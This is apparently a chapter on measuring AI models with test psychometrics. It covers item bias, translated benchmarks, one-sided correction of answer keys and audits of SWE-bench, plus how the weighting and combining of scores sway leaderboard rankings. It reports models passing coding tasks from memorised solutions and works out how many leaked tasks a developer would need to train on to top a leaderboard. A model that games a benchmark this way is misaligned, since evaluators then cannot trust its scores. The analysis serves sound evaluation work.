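Roy Freedle, a former ETS researcher, started another dispute in 2003 with an article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He compared Black and white candidates with the same SAT scores and argued that, on the verbal section, the Black candidates tended to do worse on easy questions and better on hard ones. He thought this was because easy questions use everyday words, whose meanings can vary between communities, while hard questions use rare words that people mostly learn at school or from books.

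Freedle proposed an additional score based only on the hard questions. He calculated that it would cut the average gap between Black and white candidates by a third, and that some candidates would gain 200 to 300 points on the verbal section.

Neil Dorans of ETS replied in the same journal the next year, and at greater length in a report with a colleague. He argued that Freedle had relied on old data, measured the differences inappropriately and proposed an unfair way of scoring. Other critics pointed to guessing. Many candidates guess on a very hard question with five options, which pulls every group's success rate towards 20% and shrinks the gap between groups even when no question is biased. For example, if two groups are one unit apart on the Rasch scale and anyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, their success rates might be 70% and 50% on a middling question but 26% and 22% on a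 very hard one.

Guessing can also distort a DIF analysis. Total scores measure ability imperfectly, so groups matched on them still differ somewhat in ability. If guessing hides that difference on hard questions but not on easy ones, the hard ones will seem to favour the lower-scoring group.

In 2010 Maria Veronica Santelices and Mark Wilson repeated Freedle's analysis on more recent SAT data and tried to answer some of the technical objections. They again found that verbal questions worked differently for Black and white students, in the pattern Freedle had described. Dorans published another rebuttal that year. In 2012 Santelices and Wilson reported using IRT models to test whether guessing or poor matching had created the pattern, and found that it generally remained.

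Freedle therefore seems to have been right that there was a pattern, even though ETS firmly rejected his article. His remedy is much harder to defend, because DIF is measured relative to the rest of the test. The same figures could come from a test whose easy questions are biased against Black candidates or one whose hard questions are biased in their favour. Freedle's theory of vocabulary supports the first explanation, but the SAT answers alone can't confirm it. A better check would be whether scores on the hard questions predicted college grades more accurately, for both Black and white students. A smaller gap between the two groups' scores would not show this, because there would also be no gap if everyone guessed.

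### AI benchmarks in translation

Many multilingual AI benchmarks are translations from English, and a translated question can become harder or easier than the original. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such changes in two translated benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics problems) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). About a hundred models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, answered 250 MGSM problems in each of 11 languages and 400 Global MMLU questions in each of 7.

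Nearly every model does worse in some languages than in English, so comparing raw success rates would mostly measure that overall gap. Dhar and colleagues first used a Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty in each language. They used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested whether each remaining item was still harder or easier than its English original.

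On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items had shifted significantly. The rate varied a great deal by language, and in Swahili it was 63% for MGSM and 69% for Global MMLU. Among the items that showed DIF, the chance of a right answer changed by about 38 percentage points on average.

These percentages leave out the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stability. If no anchor shifted, the percentages with anchors included would be closer to 36% and 24%. Many of the models are probably variants of the same few base models, so they provide less independent evidence than a hundred human test-takers would, and some of the significant results may not be reliable. But an average shift of 38 points is too large to dismiss.

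The matching problem also affects the anchor items. If poor translation made every Swahili item, including the anchors, harder by the same amount, the analysis would treat this as a general difference between Swahili and English, and it would look the same as models being worse at mathematics in Swahili. To tell the two apart, someone would have to read the translations or give both versions to people fluent in both languages.

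Items whose difficulty shifts between languages do not necessarily change which model looks better. Dhar and colleagues also used the answers in one language to choose half of the items, then compared the models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the full test in another language. For MGSM, the rank correlation was typically about 0.95 for models whose answers had not been used to choose the items. For Global MMLU, it was 0.88 when they chose items with the Rasch model and 0.73 with an IRT model that also estimated discrimination and guessing. The MGSM rankings were therefore quite robust, even though nearly half of the tested mathematics problems had changed in difficulty. A problem that becomes harder for all models lowers their scores but has little effect on their order.

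Researchers can probably still use the translated test to find out which model is best at mathematics in Swahili. They should be more careful when reporting how much worse the models do in Swahili than in English, because the size of that gap depends directly on the translations. Repairing bad translations would help. Dropping every shifted item would leave the problems that translate most easily, which alone might shrink the gap.

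### Equal totals, different strengths

A DIF analysis needs groups that somebody has defined in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a related method that does not. They analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their model adds a term to the Rasch formula:

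log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b − d

As before, θ is the ability of the AI model and b is the difficulty of the item. The new term d is the distance between the model and the item on a map that the method estimates from all the answers. If two models have the same θ, the one closer to an item is more likely to answer it correctly.

Two models can have nearly equal totals but solve many different items. A small model based on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 items correctly, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239 correctly. But on 2,158 items, only one of the two was right: the Phi model on 1,086 and the DeepSeek model on 1,072.

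The 2,158 disagreements are weaker evidence of a difference between the models than the results on particular tasks. Two models of equal ability would also disagree on many items by chance, especially on items that each had a 50% chance of solving. On 250 questions about the order of adjectives, the Phi model scored 92% and the DeepSeek model 56%. On geometric shapes, the DeepSeek model led by 55.6% to 21.6%. Chance could not plausibly produce gaps that large, so which of the two models leads depends on the mix of tasks.

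Some of the differences had little to do with reasoning. In a task called Web of Lies, the model must work out whether a certain person tells the truth, and the right answer is "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. The model BgGPT got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, as if it always answered "Yes". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse, as if it always answered "No". Their scores of 49% and 51% look like those of two equally weak models. If 70% of the right answers had been "Yes", BgGPT would have scored 70% and Hebrew-Gemma 30%.

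Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from tendencies linked to the correct answer, such as doing better when that answer is "Yes" or option A. When they removed this effect from the scores, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The typical model moved 61 places, which is fairly modest among 1,348 models.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues scored 17 models by the letter of the chosen option and again by the option's full text with no letters shown. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Adjusting for the letters lowered it to 0.88, although one might have expected it to rise. Questions with different correct answers can also differ in content, so part of what the adjustment removes may be real ability. Balancing the number of "Yes" and "No" answers when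 writing the test, and reporting results for each, seems safer than correcting the total afterwards.

### What counts as a group of models

School testers usually compare groups defined by traits of legal or social concern, such as sex, race or disability. AI models have no such obvious groups, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. An evaluator could compare models from different developers, models that write out their reasoning with models that don't, or models trained before and after a benchmark became public. The last comparison could help find leaked questions. If newer models do much better than older ones with similar total scores on 30 of 300 items, those 30 may have entered the training data. If all 300 leaked to about the same extent, the analysis won't detect it, because the newer models' totals will have risen too. Scores on a set of unpublished questions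 would provide an independent measure of ability for matching the models.

In the translation study, the "groups" were language versions of a test, and the same models took all of them. "Equal ability" means something different there, because a model's ability may really differ between Swahili and English.

There are also few models to compare. Maeda and Lu note that a DIF analysis needs hundreds or even thousands of people in each group, while a developer may have released only a dozen distinct models. Running one model a thousand times does not help, because the results all come from one test-taker. Counting fifty fine-tuned copies of a model as fifty test-takers has much the same problem and makes the error bars far too small.

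The two groups can also be people and models, but the evaluator has to say which people. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, point out that the human scores for MMLU came from crowd workers. They instead gave GPT-4 and Gemini questions from an international mathematics test for eighth-graders, which allowed a comparison with 56 defined student populations. This specifies the human group but does not show that the questions have the same relative difficulty for models as for students. For example, long calculations may be easier than diagrams for models but harder than diagrams for students. The dispute over METR's time horizon is partly about a similar assumption.

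An evaluator who tries enough groupings will find items that seem to favour almost any given model. Choosing the groups before looking at the answers limits this. To avoid one-sided checking, the evaluator can review items that favour either side, not only those on which a model did surprisingly well.

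## Correcting items after the results are in

Evaluators often change a test after models have taken it. They find a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or a scoring program that rejects "1/2" because the key has "0.5", then fix the fault and recalculate the scores. Most of these corrections are improvements. But evaluators rarely have time to recheck every item, and their checking easily becomes one-sided. They usually investigate when a strong model fails a question, but not when it passes for a bad reason, such as overly lenient scoring.

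### How correct repairs can make a score worse

Suppose a model takes a 100-item test and deserves 80 marks. The scorer makes ten mistakes, failing 5 right answers and passing 5 wrong ones:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Marked as failures | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Suppose a model's recorded score is 80%, but 5% of the items were wrongly marked as failures and another 5% were wrongly marked as passes. The mistakes cancel out, so the recorded score is accurate. An evaluator who corrects only the wrongly failed items will report 85%, which is 5 points too high.

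Honest evaluators have a practical reason to check the failures first. In this example, one in four failures is a scoring mistake, compared with one in sixteen passes, so evaluators find four times as many mistakes per hour by checking failures as by checking passes.

Checking only the failures can still bring a score closer to the truth. If the scorer wrongly passes *a* answers and wrongly fails *b*, the recorded score is off by the difference. After the evaluator corrects the wrong failures, the score is too high by *a*, so the correction helps if *b* is more than twice *a*. With 10 wrong failures and 2 wrong passes, for example, the score goes from 8 points too low to 2 points too high. But an evaluator who never checks the passes doesn't know *a*.

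Scientists check their own results in a similarly lopsided way. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, describes a study of 165 experiments in three molecular-biology laboratories. The scientists blamed how they had run the experiment for 88% of the results that went against their expectations, but gave expected results little or no scrutiny. An analysis of more than 250 psychology papers found that over a tenth of the p-values were wrong. More than 90% of the errors that changed whether a result was statistically significant favoured the researchers' expectations. Journals' preference for significant results may have contributed, but careless errors alone should have split more evenly.

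### How OpenAI filtered and then abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, gives a model the code of one of 12 open-source Python projects and a real issue reported by the project's users. The model changes the code to resolve the issue, and hidden tests check the change. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check their own solutions, so some tests reject other solutions that work just as well.

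In 2024 OpenAI suspected SWE-bench underestimated models' abilities. It had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks in all, and OpenAI made 500 of the rest into SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

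The developers reviewed every task in the sample, whether or not a model had solved it, so OpenAI did not choose the tasks one-sidedly. The review form was more one-sided. It asked reviewers to rate vague descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions, both of which make models look worse than they are. To report a test that accepted bad solutions, reviewers had only an open field for other problems.

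OpenAI took the higher score as confirmation of its suspicion. Part of the rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks, since the share that would take an engineer more than an hour fell from about 22% to under 10%. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably accounted for some of the rise.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. In 49 the tests required details of one particular solution, in 26 they checked for features that the description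 never mentioned, and 7 had other problems. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks for such flaws, so the 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were hard for o3. Based on the audit, at least 16% of all 500 tasks were flawed, which is already more than the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. The audit did not determine how many of the 362 had tests so lenient that a bad solution could pass.

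OpenAI did find another reason to distrust passes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently because its training data included the solutions or related material. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model recalled from the project's release history that the parameter existed. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every task in the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

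The scores therefore had errors in both directions, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many passes came from memory. If it had only dropped the 82 flawed tasks, a model that had solved 400 of the 500, including 31 of the flawed ones, would have gone from 80% to 88%, and any passes from memory on the remaining tasks would still have counted. OpenAI made the better decision and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It concluded that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

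That recommendation did not last long either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200. This time the list of possible faults included tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the other review did so in 4.1% (about 30). Undeserved passes were common enough to matter once reviewers looked for them, and there may be more among the 445 unflagged tasks, which got no detailed review.

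### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Investigating failures is often the right thing to do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. In the final grading, GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then they consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases. After the runs, the researchers also widened the grading key for two problems whose wording had left a convention open.

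It would have been absurd to leave those answers marked wrong, but the paper describes no similar check of the answers first marked right. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a wrong pass would generally require the specialist and the model to make the same mistake. That is unlikely to happen by chance, though somewhat more likely for the problems that specialists had solved with help from AI tools. Correcting even two such mistakes would lower the score only from 98% to 94%. Checking the failures therefore almost certainly brought the score closer to the truth. A few independent solutions to problems that Astra had passed would have made the result more convincing, though a typical problem would take a leading specialist up to about a day.

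Larger corrections are harder to judge. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six older benchmarks. For four of these, the physicists reviewed the 250 of 502 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 238 of the failures to faulty questions, wrong keys or bad marking, and 12 to the model. They did not review the 252 questions it had passed.

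One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, whose difficulty filter had probably raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 104 of the 202 text questions at least once. The reviewers threw out 86 of the other 98 as faulty, which left 116 questions and raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 of the 98 failures, faulty or not, would have raised the score by about as much, so the correction is only as reliable as the reviewers' judgement of each failure. Some of the 104 questions the model solved are probably faulty too.

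Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and disagreed on 56. In 22 of these disagreements, only one reviewer attributed the failure to the model. A third review settled each disagreement. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 failures (14%), so the main finding about the failures seems to hold.

Ansari and colleagues have better evidence from the other two benchmarks, where experts checked every question they took on, regardless of how the model had done. On CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions in condensed matter theory, they found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Adding a missing assumption may also make a question a little easier, but that could hardly account for 26 points. The older benchmarks understated what the model could do, although the size of the correction is less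 certain where nobody checked the questions the model got right.

### Hiding the result from the people who check

Physicists have long worried about this problem. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 were all off by about 17 kilometres per second in the same direction. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman quote a suggestion that the investigators stopped looking for errors once they were close to the accepted value, much as Einstein and de Haas had done. Klein and Roodman caution that shared faults in technique can also make measurements cluster.

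The remedy is blind analysis, which hides the result until the researchers have finished checking. In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he did not learn the true angle until the end. He couldn't calculate the ratio without the angle, so he couldn't favour corrections that moved the ratio towards the value he expected. Modern teams often have a computer add a secret number to the result and remove it once they have settled the whole analysis.

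The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the method. In a passage quoted by the Berkeley researcher Garret Christensen, they recommend that a team agree to publish whatever result appears and label any further analysis "post-blind". The label lets researchers openly fix any real errors they find after seeing the result.

A reviewer of an AI benchmark could solve each question and correct its key before seeing any model's answer. The reviewer would then mark the answers against the corrected key without knowing which model wrote them or how the scorer had marked them. The experts who checked CMT-Benchmark were supposed to do part of this by outlining their own approach before reading the official solution.

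*Flexible Yet Fair*, a proposal for psychology, points out that blinding takes extra time and needs a second person to keep the secret. Blinding can also hide something obvious. Klein and Roodman recount how a team searching for a rare particle decay concentrated so hard on reducing background noise that it missed a signal it could have seen on the first day. An evaluation team that hides too much might similarly overlook a scoring program that fails every model. Klein and Roodman also doubt that blinding can work when people inspect events one by one. Correcting a benchmark is largely that kind of work, and a reviewer may recognize a model's style. Sigweni and Shepperd, however, found blinding relatively straightforward when they tried it on a software engineering experiment.

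MacCoun and Perlmutter note that researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the results they want. This drawback may matter more in practice, and it also applies to a company about to announce a new model.

### Checking a random sample of passes and failures

Evaluators who can't recheck everything can draw random samples of both passes and failures and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. If P is the number of recorded passes, F the number of recorded failures, x the share of sampled passes that are wrong and y the share of sampled failures that are wrong, the corrected score is

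P(1 − x) + Fy

In the 100-item example, x is 5/80 and y is 5/20 if the samples are representative. The formula gives 75 + 5 = 80, the true score.

The drawback is that reviewers must spend much of their time on items that turn out to be fine. A small sample of passes isn't enough, because each error found in it stands for several others. If the evaluator checked all 20 failures but only 20 of the 80 passes, the corrected score would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, almost as large as the bias the sample is meant to remove. Sampling is easier with larger benchmarks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews. Adding a random 60 of the 362 unaudited tasks, with six engineers on each, would have taken 360 more. If none of the 60 had tests that were too lenient, the share of tasks with such tests among all 362 would probably have been below 5%.

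Medical researchers comparing a new diagnostic test with an established one may retest only the samples on which the two disagree. This can raise the measured agreement but never lower it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* retested 62 such samples and reported better agreement afterwards. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated the disagreements, but reported the findings without recalculating the test's performance. This safeguard takes almost no extra work, though it leaves known errors in the main figure. AI evaluators could publish the original score next to the corrected one and state how many passes and failures they rechecked.

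## Weighting tasks and combining scores

A model may have separate scores for coding, physics and office work, but readers usually want a single number. A score that combines several tests is called a composite index, and its maker has to decide how much each test counts. Two people who agree on every test score can therefore disagree about which model is best if they weight the tests differently.

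### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight of a test is the share of the combined score that the evaluation's maker assigns to it, such as 25%. Its effective weight is its influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much models' scores on the test vary. If all models score about the same on a test, it can hardly change their order, whatever its nominal weight.

Suppose an index gives two tests 50% each. Scores on the first have a standard deviation of 2 points, scores on the second have one of 20 points, and the two are uncorrelated. The second test then accounts for 99% of the variation in the total. In general,

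effective weight = w × cov(X, C) / var(C)

where w is the nominal weight, X stands for the models' scores on the test and C for their totals. The variance, var, measures how much the totals vary, and the covariance, cov, measures how far scores and totals vary together. The effective weights of all the tests add up to 100%.

A saturated test, on which the leading models all score close to the maximum, has almost no effective weight when comparing them. If they all score between 93% and 95% on a test that counts for 6% of the total score, that test can separate their totals by at most 0.12 points.

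With a plain average, the maker still has to decide what to average. Take a benchmark with 400 coding tasks and 100 science tasks. Averaging over tasks gives coding 80% of the weight, and averaging over subjects gives it 50%. (METR faces a similar choice with families of related tasks when it calculates time horizons.)

The maker can also divide each test's scores by their standard deviation before averaging, so that tests with equal weights have more equal influence on the result. But each test's influence then depends on which models are in the table, since adding a few weak models widens the spread on some tests more than on others. Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies the noise on a saturated test, where noise accounts for much of the remaining difference between models.

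### The weights of a real index

Artificial Analysis is a company that runs its own tests of AI models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5.0 in October, with nine tests in four categories worth 25% each:

| Category | Test | Nominal weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes |
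| | GDP.pdf | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | No |

The tests differ greatly in length. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index includes 40 physics questions from CritPt and 3,000 factual questions from AA-Omniscience. A plain average over all 5,156 questions and tasks would give AA-Omniscience 58% of the weight and CritPt less than 1%. With the published weights, one CritPt question counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions.

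The way a score is rescaled also affects its effective weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, explains that the index subtracts 500 from this rating and divides by 2,000 before applying the 15% weight. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to a model's total. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points without changing the nominal weight.

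The other choice is a difficulty filter. CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models would also solve the other 30, the gap on the full set would be 6.3 points. In that case, the filter makes the gap 1.75 times as large, which affects the difference in their index scores as much as raising CritPt's weight from 10% to 17.5% would.

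Artificial Analysis has revised the index several times in 2026. When version 4.0 replaced three older tests in January, the top score fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported, although no model had got worse. In June the company shifted the index towards multi-step tasks and tool use, and gave the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. In September it cut GDPval-AA to 10%, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% to make the index harder for AI developers to game. It removed GDPval-AA in October. Version 5.0 raised the weight of private tests to 60%.

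These reasons are sensible and don't require an opinion about which model should win, but the revisions still affect the ranking. In version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis published in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points. Fable was stronger on AA-Briefcase and the scientific coding test SciCode, while Astra was stronger on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Version 5.0 removed SciCode, among other changes. In that version, Astra came second with 57 points, behind the newer Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable was no longer in the top three.

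The measured gap between open and closed models also changed. The best open-weights model (one that anyone can download and run) was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5.0. The weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet been released. People who disagree about whether open models have nearly caught up can each quote the figure that supports their view.

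The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks are public. This is evidence against the explanation that open models had trained on public tests and so did worse on private ones. These two tests and CritPt have 35% of the nominal weight and account for about 8.5 of the 12 points between Kimi and Claude Opus 5.5. The larger gap therefore reflects performance on difficult science and specialist knowledge more than the models' general capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi scored higher than any other model.

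Other changes made little difference. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and most totals moved by less than a point. The largest change was 2.7 points, and the same models stayed at the top of the ranking.

Equal weights for the four categories are easy to explain, but nobody has shown that science matters exactly as much as coding. How much each matters depends on what the reader wants a model for. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for single professions. According to its methodology, these give an ability more weight if it comes up more often in the field's real tasks. The finance index gives 30% to business knowledge and 30% to multi-step office work. Users can check weights like these against their own work, which they can't do with a weight for "general intelligence".

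### How a small change can reverse a lead

Suppose two models have these scores in the four categories:

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | Coding 20%, science 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Model B | 55 | 60 | 50 | 53 | 54.5 | 54.0 |

With equal weights, model A leads by half a point. Moving two and a half percentage points of weight from coding to science produces a tie, and moving five puts model B ahead by half a point. An evaluator who already prefers B could easily defend the five-point shift by arguing that science is harder to fake or more important to society. One who prefers A could point out that far more people use AI for coding than for science.

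If A scored at least as high as B in every category, no choice of positive weights could put B ahead. This is quick to check and settles some arguments about weights. When each model leads in some category, some set of weights will put each one ahead, and the question is whether those weights are reasonable. In version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, six models each lead at least one of the nine tests.

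Real leads can be less sensitive to weighting than the invented one. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra by one point overall, scoring 4 points higher on FrontierCode and 4 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science. Based on the rounded totals, an evaluator would have to move about 12 of FrontierCode's 15 percentage points of weight to Terminal-Bench-Science to tie the two models.

Sha and Zhao (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *BenchScope*, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and re-ranked 4,576 models with each set. A model other than the usual leader came first in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once.

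Those weights were often extreme. When every combination is equally likely, the largest of six weights averages 41% and the smallest under 3%. Sha and Zhao also tried weights that mostly stayed within about 5 percentage points of equal, and the leader still changed in 12% of trials. With weights more lopsided than in the main test, it changed in 63%. The 38% figure therefore depends on how far the evaluator is willing to depart from equal weights. Many of the 4,576 models are variants of one another, so some changes of leader may have been between nearly identical models.

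The choice of benchmarks mattered too. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the equal average counted nearly the same ranking twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, about 97% of model pairs kept their order, but the leader dropped to fourth. They also tried every set of four benchmarks and found that the best set agreed with the full ranking on about 97% of pairs and the worst on about 88%.

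They concluded that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This is probably right for the modest changes in weight that evaluators usually argue about. But their results for weights mostly concern which model comes first, while their results for subsets of benchmarks concern the whole ranking, so the two are hard to compare directly. Leaving out a benchmark is also the same as giving it a weight of zero. A safer conclusion is therefore that large changes in weight affect the ranking more than small ones, and that evaluators make the largest changes when they decide which benchmarks to include.

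### Scoring rules as hidden weights

The scoring rule can give some tasks much more influence than others, even when every task nominally counts the same. GSO and SWE-fficiency are benchmarks on which AI agents try to make existing software run faster. Both compare the agent's patch (its change to the code) with a reference patch known to speed up the program.

GSO counts a task as solved if the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference, and reports the share of tasks solved. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference speed-up to get a ratio r for each task, and combines the ratios from N tasks with a harmonic mean:

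score = N / Σ(1/r)

Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. Suppose one agent matches the reference speed-up on 99 of 100 tasks and gets the minimum ratio on the last, while another achieves half the reference speed-up on all 100. GSO's rule gives the first agent 99% and the second 0%. SWE-fficiency's rule gives the first 100/(99 + 1,000), or about 0.09, and the second 0.5. The rules rank the agents in opposite orders, and there are fair reasons for using either.

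*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agents that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. The two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. An agent running GPT-5 was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

The benchmarks also have different tasks, so Chen and colleagues rescored the existing results to separate the effect of the tasks from that of the scoring rules. The number of disagreements fell from 9 to 6 when they applied GSO's rule to both benchmarks, but rose to 11 when they applied SWE-fficiency's. The scoring rules therefore explain only part of the mismatch, and agreeing on one rule wouldn't necessarily reduce it.

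The harmonic mean gave a few of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks most of the weight in each agent's score. An agent's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, compared with about 2% in an ordinary average. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which limits how much any single task can lower the score, six of the eight agents changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, behind two agents that beat the reference on more tasks.

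A heavy penalty suits a company for which one disastrous patch would be unacceptable, but it is much less suitable for measuring how an agent usually performs. AutomationBench-AA, part of the Intelligence Index, involves the same kind of choice because it gives partial credit. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under that rule but completed only 41.6% of the tasks in full. People may prefer whichever figure better fits their expectations about whether AI will transform office work.

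### Combining rankings

Some leaderboards try to avoid the problem of different scales by ignoring how far apart the scores are. Each test only ranks the models, as a voter ranks candidates, and a rule combines the rankings. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, has shown that every such rule has drawbacks.

Majority voting can go round in a circle. If one test ranks three models X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and another ranks them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y on two tests out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the difficulty is general. With three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

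- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- It puts X above Y if every voter does.
- It ranks X and Y only by how the voters rank those two.
- It doesn't let one voter decide everything.

Mean win rate, a popular rule for combining benchmark scores, violates the condition that the ranking of two models should depend only on how they compare with each other. A model's mean win rate is the share of rivals it beats on each test, averaged across the tests. Suppose A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two, so A leads by 60% to 40%. Then a weaker model, C, joins the leaderboard. It comes last on the three tests that A wins, but beats A and loses to B on the other two. A's win rate stays at 60%, while B's rises to 70%, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. Whoever chooses the models to compare can therefore influence which one wins without changing the tests.

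Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that Stanford's HELM benchmark suite first used mean win rate, then adopted the mean score for a new leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. They also discuss another theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, under which voters can manipulate any reasonable voting rule with at least three candidates. In a benchmark, where tests take the place of voters, developers can't directly change how a test ranks models, but they can train a model on the test, which has a similar effect.

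Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. They assumed that training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and leave its other scores unchanged. This table shows the result for the median model:

| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
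| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate was the hardest to rig, because huge gains on a few tasks can't make up for losing to most other models on the rest. In practice, training on leaked tasks would seldom produce perfect scores, so developers would probably need to train on more tasks than the table shows. The median model also isn't the one most likely to be trained on leaked tasks to reach the top of the ranking. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would be enough for 14% of the models to reach the top under the mean score and 5% under mean win rate.

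An evaluator who chooses mean win rate therefore gets more protection against a developer who trains on the test, but less against a biased choice of rival models. The theorems guarantee only that some set of rankings will cause problems, so an individual leaderboard can still be reliable. In both of these suites, one model beat every other in pairwise majority votes, so there was no cycle for first place.

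### When most weightings agree

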